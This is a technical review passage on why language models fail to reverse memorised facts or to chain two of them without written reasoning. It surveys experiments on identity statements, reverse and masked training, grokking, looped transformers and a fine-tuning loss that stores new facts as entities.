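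The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help either. The model learned to copy the name in the question, and answered "Bob" to about 60% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?". To raise accuracy on the reversed questions to about 50%, the researchers had to rephrase the statement as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and combine it with "The name of Bob is Bob" and the forward fact. A second dataset, of parents and children, gave a similar result.

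Repeating the forward facts made a large difference. The 50% result came from models that saw each forward fact six times for every copy of the other statements. Ma and colleagues infer that most of the learning should come from the forward facts, with the identity statements only steering it. In this case at least, repeating a fact in one fixed form made it easier to use in another, but only when the models were also trained on the right additional data.

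The length of the names mattered even more. When the researchers replaced the names with numbers such as "34", each a single token, accuracy reached nearly 100%. The ordinary names had two tokens, and accuracy fell to 10% with three-token names such as "Catalina". The derivation treats each person as one symbol, but a full name such as "Gene Finley" would normally have several tokens, so the derivation applies much better to the numbers than to real names.

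The 50% is also close to a best case. Accuracy depended on weight decay, the setting that discourages large weights, and ranged from 12% to 55% across the values tested. For their main experiments, the researchers used the value that gave the highest accuracy on the reversed questions.

"The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" resembles the reversed fact but doesn't literally state it, because it doesn't mention Bob. The same statement is true of any married woman, whoever her husband is, and a model can complete it by copying the only name in the question.

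But the model has also learned that Alice's husband is Bob. If the words "Alice's husband" produce an internal state similar to the one for "Bob", then the sentence trains the model to give Alice as the wife of someone represented as Bob, which amounts to training on the reversed fact in different words. Ma and colleagues' own analysis is similar. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, so a model that learns who the wife of "Alice's husband" is may give the same answer for "Bob". The failure of the plain statement also fits this explanation, since that statement contains neither the husband nor the word "wife".

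The experiment therefore shows that a next-word predictor can answer a question in the reverse of the trained order without seeing the reversed sentence. Whether the model has learned a general rule for reversing facts remains untested, because every couple in the test had its own rephrased sentence in the training data. A stricter test would leave that sentence out for half of the couples. The method has little practical use at present, since anyone who can write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" for each couple can just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice".

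### Training in both directions

Most other remedies train the model to predict each name from the other. The most direct is to reverse the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards, with chosen strings such as names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even an internet's worth of ordinary text will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will seldom appear in both orders.

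Another approach keeps the training text the same and changes what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. On one version of the celebrity test, GLM reached about 80% accuracy and Llama 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with BICO, a method designed to reduce the bias towards one direction, raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

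*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigated which part of such training matters by testing two methods. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In masked fine-tuning, an ordinary next-word model is given a sentence with words hidden, followed by the full sentence, and learns to write the full version. In both cases, most facts appeared in both directions during training, and the researchers tested the model on facts that had appeared in only one. Models trained on next-word prediction without masking scored near zero on these facts, even with so many reversed examples in training.

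| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most. A model trained on "A is B" must give A when asked the reversed question. When the researchers never hid A, so the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets, even though the model could see the text on both sides of the hidden words. The celebrity score may exaggerate the effect because each name appears in only one fact, so a model that never has to predict the name there gets no practice writing it.

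Hiding A is not always enough, either. For masked language modelling on the artificial symbols, only training that hid both A and B worked reliably. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why the training might not match the test. If the model sees "A is B" with A hidden, it learns to recover A from a B on its right. In a question that begins "B is", the B is on the left, so what the model learned may not carry over.

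They show how it can carry over in a one-layer model. What the word B contributes to the score of A is

contribution = attention paid to B × strength of the link from B to A

Many current models encode position in a way that affects only how much attention a word receives. The link is then the same wherever B stands, so training that strengthens it in one arrangement also helps in the other. In tests on short strings of symbols, one-layer masked models trained in one direction got 34% to 56% of reversed questions right, while next-word models got none. For strings of ten symbols, reverse accuracy rose from 11.5% when the position encoding also altered the content of each word to 43.1% with the most common current encoding and 99.8% with one that only adds a bias for distance.

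Larger diffusion models still have trouble recalling facts in reverse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". They then fine-tuned it to answer the question "A's parent is whom?" and tested it on four other questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is A's parent?" | B | 92.0% |
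| "Whose child is A?" | B | 24.5% |
| "Whose parent is B?" | A | 24.9% |
| "Who is B's child?" | A | 46.7% |

He and colleagues present this as proof that diffusion models also have the reversal curse. However, the model did worse on "Whose child is A?", which runs in the trained direction, than on "Who is B's child?", which runs in reverse. Direction alone therefore can't explain the pattern, and much of the difficulty seems to come from the change of wording or relation. This may reconcile the result with that of Zhu and colleagues, whose diffusion model was trained on thousands of inverse pairs and several forms of question. About 27% of LLaDA's errors came from breaking up multi-token names, similar to the trouble Ma and colleagues had with longer names.

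*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes such failures by distinguishing facts available in a model from those reachable from a given question. Training on both sides of a sentence may make the reversed fact available without making it reachable from every question about it.

### One stored fact or two

A person who knows that Bob is Alice's husband appears to hold a single fact that they can recall from either name. A model trained with masking might do the same, or it might store the link from Alice to Bob separately from the link from Bob to Alice.

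Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs that a model stores a fact and its reverse as a single entry. They recorded activity in the feedforward blocks at the point where the model gives its answer, once for a fact and once for its reverse. If both questions drew on the same stored fact, the two patterns should be similar, but they were far apart under both kinds of masked training.

Even if the patterns for a fact and its reverse are far apart, they could still have a regular connection, such as a fixed step that leads from any fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted one pattern from the other and trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. When the language model had been trained with masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. When the model had been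 trained with masked language modelling, the classifier mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that models trained with either method probably store the two directions separately.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The patterns come from just before the model produces B in one case and A in the other, so they would probably differ even if both answers came from the same memory. Also, the classifier could detect only linear relationships, and the researchers do not rule out a more complicated one.

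Accuracy falls to zero when A is never hidden, which is stronger evidence that the two directions are stored as separate entries. The theory of Jeon and colleagues fits this result well. In their model, the link from B to A is the same whichever comes first in the sentence, but it is a different number from the link from A to B. Hiding A trains the link from B to A, and hiding B trains the other. On this account, masked training succeeds because it trains both links, whereas next-word prediction on "A is B" trains only the link from A to B.

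Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, ask why a model should need two entries. They trained ordinary transformers, without masking, on facts in which every person and relation was a single symbol with its own embedding. The models saw facts about one set of people in both directions and facts about another set in only one. The models then reversed the one-directional facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 with 1 to 18 layers (the score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect). When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, with ten people sharing each first name and ten sharing each last name, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

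One of two proposed causes is that a transformer may represent the same entity inconsistently. It builds its representation of a subject in the lower layers, from the tokens of the name, and its representation of an answer in the upper layers, just before writing it. These two representations need not match. If the model learns that Alice's husband is Bob, it learns about Bob as an answer, and that may be of no use when a question starts from Bob.

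The other is entanglement, in which people with similar names activate some of the same units in the network, so a correction meant for one person also changes the other. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiments, where new place names interfered with old ones.

To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the answer's representation instead of its name, and that represents a person the same way whether they are the subject or the answer. This model could reverse facts, although its performance dropped as the model got deeper or more people shared a name. Replacing part of the model with a memory layer that keeps people with different names separate improved performance by a large margin. A memory layer in an ordinary transformer did not help, so consistent representation seems to be the more basic requirement.

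Wang and Sun agree with Coda-Forno and colleagues that ordinary training leaves the two directions unconnected, but disagree about what a remedy should do. Masked training gives the model practice at recovering A from B for each fact. In Wang and Sun's experiment with single symbols, the model had no such practice for the test facts and instead applied a rule learned from facts about other people. If that result holds more widely, models that treat a subject and an answer as unrelated need this practice, but transformers in general do not necessarily need it.

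The evidence so far supports Coda-Forno and colleagues' description of current remedies, and Wang and Sun's explanation of why such remedies are necessary. The identity bridge supports Wang and Sun's explanation because it worked without any example that gave Bob's name and asked for Alice, and worked best when each name was a single token. But Wang and Sun's solution depends on conditions that ordinary text does not meet. The designers have to know where in the network each person's representation will be, and the memory layer assumes that everyone has exactly one name. Gene Finley might appear elsewhere as "Cody Ross's son" or just "Gene", and the model would need to recognise him each time.

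A model that can reverse facts can also use them to work out new ones. If it has stored that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it can work out that the sum is 8, but it must then reverse a fact to conclude that Z is 8. Wang and Sun's redesigned model did this over several steps in problems with hundreds or thousands of stored facts. It scored higher than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, which had all the facts in the prompt and could reason in writing. Standard transformers with the facts in their weights failed consistently.

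## Combining two memorised facts: small models trained from scratch

Wang and Sun's standard transformers stored all the facts they needed but could not chain them over several steps. A two-hop query such as "Which school did Gene Finley's mother attend?" needs only two lookups, one for the mother and one for her school. Researchers often study latent reasoning on such queries in small transformers trained from scratch, because they can control whether a fact appears in the training data only alone or also as part of a chain.

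### Why the order of the layers matters

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it writes, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. The first lookup must therefore finish in lower layers than those that perform the second. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model must first identify the performer as John Lennon, then look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. If only the lower layers store the fact about his spouse, the upper layers cannot use it, because they have their own weights.

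In terms of associative memory, the lower and upper layers hold separate lookup tables. Leaving the relations aside, the score of the right school is

score = Φ(Gene Finley)ᵀ W_lower W_upper Φ(Redwood University)

If the embeddings are at right angles, this is 1 when the lower table links Gene Finley to Cody Ross and the upper table links Cody Ross to Redwood University, and 0 if either entry is missing. But a model can complete "Cody Ross went to" using only an entry in the lower table, so repeating that sentence in training need not add one to the upper table. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem depth-local storage.

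Written reasoning avoids the problem because once the model has written "Cody Ross", the name enters again at the bottom layer. Models with a geometric memory also found long paths without a chain of lookups, but the graphs had only one kind of link.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer that learned to combine stored facts by latent reasoning, though only after very long training. They gave the model 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, with each entity represented by a single symbol. They used 95% of the facts (the practised facts) to build two-hop examples, which gave only the first entity, the two relations and the final answer. The model saw the other 5% (the isolated facts) only on their own.

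The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers had already seen this delayed generalisation on small algorithmic tasks and called it grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much two solutions have to store. The training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for each practised fact, or 273,600 examples for 38,000 facts. A model that memorises every two-hop answer as well as the facts must store 311,600 items. A model that chains facts needs to store at most 76,000, with one copy of each practised fact in the lower layers and another in the upper layers. The model in training memorises the answers first, but weight decay favours the solution that stores less and gradually moves the model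 towards it.

Several results support this account. The model generalised sooner with stronger weight decay or a higher ratio of two-hop examples to facts. At a ratio of 18 to 1, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio did not speed up generalisation. Wang and colleagues also altered the model's internal state for the bridge entity and checked whether the answer changed. Early in training, the alteration had little effect, so the model was probably recalling whole answers. The effect grew greatly as the model began to generalise.

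Continued training on the same examples thus helped long after recall was perfect, as it did in Wu and colleagues' first phase. But even after 2 million steps, the model could not combine two of the isolated facts. The storage argument predicts this, because the upper layers need copies only of facts that were used as the second step in training.

The model did much better when it had to compare two facts, for example to say which of two people is older. After long training, it could compare ages that had never appeared in a training comparison. The two lookups in a comparison don't depend on each other, so the lower layers can do both at once and one copy of each fact is enough. This is good evidence that the difficulty comes from doing lookups in sequence, not from using two facts together.

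A small model can sometimes use memorised facts to solve a harder version of the comparison task. Wang and colleagues withheld some people's ages and gave the model only comparisons between them and people of known age. The model then compared two people of unknown age with 99.3% accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, had the facts in their prompts and scored at most 37.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. However, the small model had trained at length on this one kind of problem.

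### Four tests of the same ability

Testing two isolated facts together does not show which one causes the failure. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the two facts separately, using the same numbers of layers, facts and two-hop examples as the earlier experiment.

Suppose that the facts about Gene Finley's mother and Cody Ross's school are practised. The model has also learned two isolated facts, that Ann Lee's teacher is Cody Ross and that Cody Ross's employer is Northgate Bank. The four test sets then correspond to these queries, none of which appeared in training:

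| First fact | Second fact | Query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | The school of Gene Finley's mother | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | The school of Ann Lee's teacher | over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | The employer of Gene Finley's mother | almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | The employer of Ann Lee's teacher | almost 0% |

The model recalled all four facts equally well when tested on each separately. It could combine two facts if the second had already served as a second step in training, but otherwise failed even after 3.5 million training steps.

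Practising a fact in the first position does not teach the model to use it in the second either. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the four-way test, removed certain facts from the second position in every training example but kept them in the first. The model then failed on exactly those queries that needed these facts second. The success with isolated first facts also depended on the share of facts practised, appearing at 80% but not at 50% or 30%.

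### What the upper layers learn

To see where each lookup happens, Zhang and colleagues passed the model's internal states through its output layer, which turns them into probabilities for words. By layer 5, the state at the first relation ("mother") gave a high probability to the bridge entity. The state at the second relation ("school") began to favour the final answer at layer 6. The second lookup therefore seems to start just above layer 5.

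They then tested whether the model represents Cody Ross the same way whichever fact leads to her. For example, in a query about Gene Finley's mother, they would replace the layer-5 state for Cody Ross with the state the model forms for "Ann Lee's teacher". Early in training, such swaps usually made the answer wrong. Swaps between practised facts began to preserve the correct answer as the model learned to combine practised facts. Swaps that used an isolated fact began to work later, when the model also began to answer queries with an isolated fact in first position. Adding random noise to the state instead lowered accuracy, so the model was using that state.

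This explains the second row of the table. Once "Ann Lee's teacher" and "Gene Finley's mother" produce the same representation, the upper layers can process them the same way. The swap is a better test than reading off the name, because a name can be readable before the model can use it. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the bridge entity was readable for 92% of practised facts while the model was still only memorising.

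The failures in the last two rows come from the upper layers. When the model answers a single-fact question about Cody Ross's employer, it has retrieved Northgate Bank by layer 5, and the upper layers only pass it on. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the final state from the layer-5 state. It was almost exact for single facts but fitted two-hop queries much less well, because the upper layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation.

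Stopping layers 6 to 8 from drawing on earlier words hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop queries nearly to zero. Evidently, learning a fact on its own does not train the upper layers to retrieve it.

If this explanation is right, teaching the isolated facts directly to the upper layers should solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues took the layer-5 representations of an entity and a relation, fed them into layer 6 and trained the upper layers to produce the right object. They alternated this with ordinary training so that the model kept its other abilities. Accuracy on both failing test sets rose substantially, although the model had seen no two-hop example containing the isolated facts. This result is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because the added training changes where a fact is stored without showing the model how to combine it with other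 facts.

### The same limit in sentences

Karmim, Martí and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on invented biographies (*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, 2026). They gave each of 100,000 people six attributes, a friend and an enemy. Each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's most successful condition. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about a single fact, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

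The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data, in nine combinations of formats. This raised GPT-2's two-hop accuracy to as much as 76% for the people in those statements whose questions it had not seen in fine-tuning. For people absent from the statements, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every combination.

Only statements that left out the friend's name were effective by themselves. In plain English they gave 54%, but statements that named the friend gave 2%. A sentence that names the friend lets the model predict the birthday with a single lookup, so it may not train the model to do the second lookup.

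Even the 76% may overstate what the models learned. The pretraining text included two-hop facts about these people, so the models could have memorised some of the answers directly. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer applies the same layers more than once, feeding the output of one pass into the next. If the first pass finds Cody Ross, the second can retrieve a fact about her using the same weights that are used for single questions about her. In principle, the model then needs only one copy of each fact, whether the fact is used in the first step or the second.

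Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers of their model share weights with the lower four. They tested this design on their symbolic facts and on real facts from Wikidata.

| First fact | Second fact | Symbols | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | 84% | 66% |

The exact figures are uncertain, as an appendix to the paper gives the symbolic results for the second and fourth rows as about 80% and 60%. The Wikidata test is also less natural than it sounds, because the researchers chose an unusually dense set of facts around 100 well-connected people to get the same 7.2 two-hop examples per practised fact.

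Kohli and colleagues independently found that looped models could combine isolated facts, while an ordinary eight-layer model with the same amount of computation could not. The looped models first memorised the training data, then learned to combine practised facts, and much later learned to combine isolated ones. When trained on longer chains, they could also follow chains longer than any in training if the researchers increased the number of loops, although too many loops made their answers worse.

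Looping is not always enough to combine two facts, because the second pass must also recognise the output of the first. In a stricter test, Fu and colleagues trained a model on single facts about two separate populations, but on two-hop examples about only one. A plain looped model scored 71.1% on new queries about the population with two-hop examples and 8.3% on the other.

After the first pass, this model gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1, but its internal state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the entity's embedding. The second pass therefore received Cody Ross in a different form from the one it receives when her name is in the question. When Fu and colleagues replaced the state with an equal mix of that state and the embedding, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for both populations without further training. Their own model, DiscoLoop, adds the embeddings of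 predicted words to its internal states between passes and also reached near-perfect accuracy.

### Training on every token

Most of these experiments on symbols trained the model only on its prediction of the final answer, whereas a language model in pretraining learns from every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They used sentences in a small artificial language about two separate populations of 500 entities. There were 10,000 single facts, half about each population, and 10,000 two-hop sentences, all about the first population.

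An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a plain looped model and DiscoLoop all scored 1.2% or less on two-hop queries about the second population, whether they trained on answers alone or on every token. DiscoLoop's failure conflicts with Fu and colleagues' result. Zhang and Chen traced the failure to the position where the model gives its answer. There, the first pass had memorised the two-hop answers and the second pass copied them. When Zhang and Chen prevented this copying in the symbolic version of the task, two runs reached 97% and 100%. They could not tell why the original DiscoLoop had avoided the problem.

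To get models that did combine the unpractised facts, they designed Baton, a family of looped models. Between the two passes, these models put the predicted bridge entity's embedding in a separate slot for the second pass to read.

Training on every token can interfere with the first lookup. After "Gene Finley's mother's", the next word might be "school", "employer" or any other relation that Cody Ross has. In the simplest version of Baton, the same state had to be used both to look up Cody Ross and to predict this next word, and the model never learned to combine the facts. When Zhang and Chen removed that prediction from training, all four runs learned to combine them, peaking at 81% to 98%, but later lost almost all of this ability.

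Another version avoids the conflict by finding the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no word to predict. The next table gives its average accuracy over six runs on two-hop queries about the second population.

| Training | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99% | 99% |
| Every token | 78% | 49% |
| Every token, without the second relation | 96% | 61% |
| Every token, idealised targets | 93% | 58% |
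| Idealised targets, without the second relation | 100% | 99% |

"Without the second relation" means that the model didn't have to predict words such as "school" after "Gene Finley's mother's". With idealised targets, the model learned to give equal probability to every relation that could come next, instead of predicting the one in the sentence. The targets therefore didn't depend on which questions happened to be in the training set. Accuracy still declined, so memorising which questions were included was not the only reason the model lost the ability.

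The models retained the facts despite the decline. At the end of training, they still answered every question about the second population correctly. The first pass still found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop queries in 17 of the 18 runs that Zhang and Chen examined. Supplying the correct entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss came in the second lookup. For the population that had appeared in two-hop sentences, accuracy stayed close to 100%.

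Doubling the number of two-hop sentences did not help the second population. A decline can occur even without training on every token. With rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order in current models, four of six runs trained on answers alone ended with a clear loss. Zhang and Chen do not know why the second lookup deteriorates.

### Implications for ordinary pretraining

These results suggest that an ordinary language model may memorise an obscure fact perfectly and still be unable to use it as the second step of latent reasoning, however often training repeats it. Well-known facts are more likely to be usable this way, since web text may use them as both first and second steps. But natural text probably contains far fewer two-hop examples per fact than the training data in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.5 per fact for one collection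 of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 7.2 in their own data. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could make up for this shortage.

Success in training on answers alone is also weak evidence about pretraining. Even a model designed to combine facts can learn to do so and then lose the ability, and tests of single facts would not reveal the loss. To detect it, a developer would have to test two-hop queries throughout training, using facts that had never served as a second step.

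It is unknown whether large models show the same decline. Zhang and Chen trained small models for 3,000 epochs on one sentence pattern, while pretraining often stops after one or two epochs of far more varied text. Pretraining may therefore end before the decline sets in, or even before the ability develops. Kohli and colleagues' looped models needed thousands of epochs before they could reliably combine isolated facts.

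## Combining two memorised facts: pretrained models taught new ones

Unlike the small transformers, pretrained models have already been trained on a huge amount of text in which one fact serves as a step towards another. To test whether this helps them combine new facts, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on invented facts. The models learned the facts but could not combine two of them without writing out the steps.

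### The two-hop curse

The researchers invented 693 chains of two facts each. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the models trained on both single facts and on the two-hop query, answered once with written reasoning and once directly. For the other 243, they trained only on the single facts and were tested on the two-hop queries. Every question came in 30 wordings, so the models saw far more variety than in rote memorisation.

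All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) recalled the single facts. They did well on the test queries when they could reason in writing, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right answers was almost the same as on shuffled answers throughout training, so these two models had not even partly learned to combine the facts.

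Balesni and colleagues called this failure the two-hop curse. Training on the 450 other chains did not prevent it. When they removed all the two-hop examples from Llama's training data, its direct answers stayed at chance and only its written reasoning got worse.

Dai and colleagues found a similar gap between recalling new facts and combining them in the small model that Wu and colleagues used. They report that recall nears its maximum within a few epochs, while the ability to combine the facts stays low for much longer. Using a larger model did not close the gap, and teaching the model more facts tended to widen it.

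### Two attempts to force the connection

One possible cause is layer order, since a model can't use the second fact if it is stored in an earlier layer than the one where the model finds the bridge entity. But if each fact landed in a random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues concluded that layer order could not be the only problem.

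To test whether Llama could combine two memorised facts, researchers trained different layers on different facts. They trained the layers up to layer 12 on who was married to whom, and layers 12 to 24 on birthplaces. They then trained the whole model on two-hop examples. The loss on the test queries fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

This seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose small transformers could combine isolated facts once the upper layers had learned them. The difference may be that Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers the internal state in which the lower layers represent an entity, whereas Llama's upper layers learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained the name "Hay". Llama's upper layers may therefore not have recognised Hay when the lower layers had retrieved the name from a question about Russ.

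The other attempt trained the first lookup directly. The researchers added a penalty at layer 10 of 32, at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". The internal state at that point had to predict the name "Hay" in one version, and resemble the embedding of "Hay" (the name's form as input to the network) in the other. Llama learned to do this for the chains in its two-hop training examples but not for the test chains, and its direct answers did not improve. As the researchers point out, the penalty also did not train the model to use the name for a second lookup.

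### Where latent reasoning succeeds

The same Llama model did better than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, even when they were mixed with ten other chains in random order. It could therefore combine two unfamiliar facts without writing out its reasoning, as long as it did not have to retrieve them from its weights.

It also did better than chance after fine-tuning on documents that contained both facts of a chain, one after the other. This is weaker evidence of reasoning, because if "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same document, the model can learn to predict one from the other without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. Accuracy fell as they put facts about other couples between the two sentences. With ten other chains in between, accuracy was back at chance, although the loss was still slightly better than chance.

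The strongest positive result came from combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that linked invented people to real things. One dataset included the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They trained Llama on these facts by rote, repeating the same wording for 20 epochs, and then asked about the real thing without naming it, for instance who created Nadia's favourite language.

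| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The invented fact (Nadia's favourite language) | over 99% |
| The real fact (the creator of Scala) | about 65% |
| Both combined, answered directly | about 20% |

The model knew only about 65% of the real facts, and it succeeded on roughly three in ten of the combinations those facts made possible. The rate is modest, but no document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model must have used both facts. A fact learned by rote can therefore serve as the first step of latent reasoning.

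Balesni and colleagues found this surprising, and ruled out the number of epochs, the learning rate and the use of paraphrases as reasons for the difference from the result with two invented facts. A possible explanation comes from the small transformers, which could combine an isolated first fact with a second fact that had already served as a second step in training. Facts about Scala have probably served as second steps many times in web text, whereas Hay's birthplace had only ever appeared by itself.

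### Early and late storage

If that explanation is right, a new fact should be harder to use as the second step than as the first. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, tested new facts in both positions in OLMo 7B. They chose 20 real cities, each with a language and a landmark, and paired them at random with 20 invented people.

In one dataset, the new fact came first. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the test asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. In the other, the new fact came second. The model learned to give John Doe's name when asked about Tokyo, and the test described the city only by its landmark.

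Over eight epochs of training on the new facts alone, the model improved on both kinds of test. However, the measure was lenient. Feng and colleagues ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the right answer's average rank, with the top rank counted as 0. With 20 names to choose from, guessing would give 9.5, and a model can score much better than that without ever ranking the right name first.

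They then looked for the parts of the network responsible, which they call extractive structures. Three groups of components (attention heads or feedforward blocks) have to work together:

- *informative components* store the new fact, such as the link from John Doe to Tokyo
- *upstream components* process the question so that it triggers the stored fact
- *downstream components* turn the result into the answer, here from Tokyo to Japanese

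To find the informative components, one can take the original model and give a single component its fine-tuned weights:

informative score = R(only this component updated) − R(original model)

R measures how well the model answers the two-hop query, for instance by the log probability of the right answer. A high score means the change in this one component carries much of the new fact. For a downstream component, the test keeps its weights unchanged and gives it the input it would receive after fine-tuning. If its output now favours the right answer, it is using the new fact. An upstream component should affect the answer more once the later layers have their new weights.

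Fine-tuning stored facts at two sites, one early in the network and one late. The early site let the model use a new fact as the first step in combining two facts, and the late site let it use one as the second. So a pretrained model may store a usable copy of a new fact in its upper layers, which the small transformers failed to do. If so, something else must cause the failure to combine two invented facts, unless the late copy is too weak to produce a right answer outright.

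Feng and colleagues also propose that extractive structures arise when a model, during pretraining, reads a consequence of a fact it already knows. The weight update from that text can then teach other components to draw on the stored fact, in whatever form the model has stored it. If so, the order of training should matter, and they confirmed this by teaching OLMo new kinds of implication. The model failed to generalise when all the facts came after their implications. They could also transfer the newly learned structures by adding and subtracting weights, without transferring the implications used to teach them.

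The effect of order is a point in favour of memorising facts early. It also fits the success of Wu and colleagues' two-phase method.

### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to reason intact but stores the new fact in the wrong form. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. It answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it may name the head of state of her old country or answer "Japan" again. On this account, fine-tuning trains the model to output the word "Japan" at the end of its computation, but the head-of-state lookup happens earlier and needs a representation of Japan as an entity.

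The main experiments changed real facts from MQuAKE, a collection of questions that chain facts together. Shi trained each model for 40 epochs on a sentence stating the changed fact and six paraphrases of it. The models then recalled the changed facts 97% to 100% of the time. Each of the 213 test questions used a changed fact first and then an unchanged one, so the answer was never the word the model had just learned to say.

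To find where the second lookup happens, Shi used patching, which replaces an internal state with one taken from another prompt. The question described the bridge entity in words, such as "the country of citizenship of" someone. At the end of that phrase, Shi inserted the state that the same model forms when it reads the entity's name in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Patching worked at layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers and failed at late layers. Across Qwen2.5-7B and a newer model, Qwen3-8B, patching at the best layers raised accuracy from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26, compared with 0.22–0.34 when the question named the entity outright. The second lookup thus seems to begin in the middle layers, and the model can't use an entity that arrives later. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lookup kept using the bridge entity until about layer 24.

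Shi then examined the same position after fine-tuning. At layer 24, the state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before training. On an unfinished-sentence version of the questions, accuracy was between 0.21 and 0.28, depending on the training method. It rose to about 0.55 when Shi patched in the new entity and changed nothing else. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model could still do the second lookup and lacked only the right input.

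### Training the model to represent the entity

The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss. Let h be the model's internal state at the end of "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and let e be the original model's state on reading "Japan" in the neutral sentence, both at the same layer. The term is the squared distance between the two, relative to the size of e:

read loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

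A similar term, the keep loss, penalises any change in the states for three other people's countries, so that Lena Hart's new citizenship doesn't spread to them. The full loss is

total loss = ordinary loss + 3 × (read loss + keep loss)

Shi applied the extra terms at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the second lookup stops using the bridge. Training included no two-hop examples. The next table gives the accuracy on the 213 questions.

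| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's original facts) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning examples | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Penalty: state must predict the bridge's name | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Penalty: state must match the bridge's embedding | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| With the read and keep losses | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

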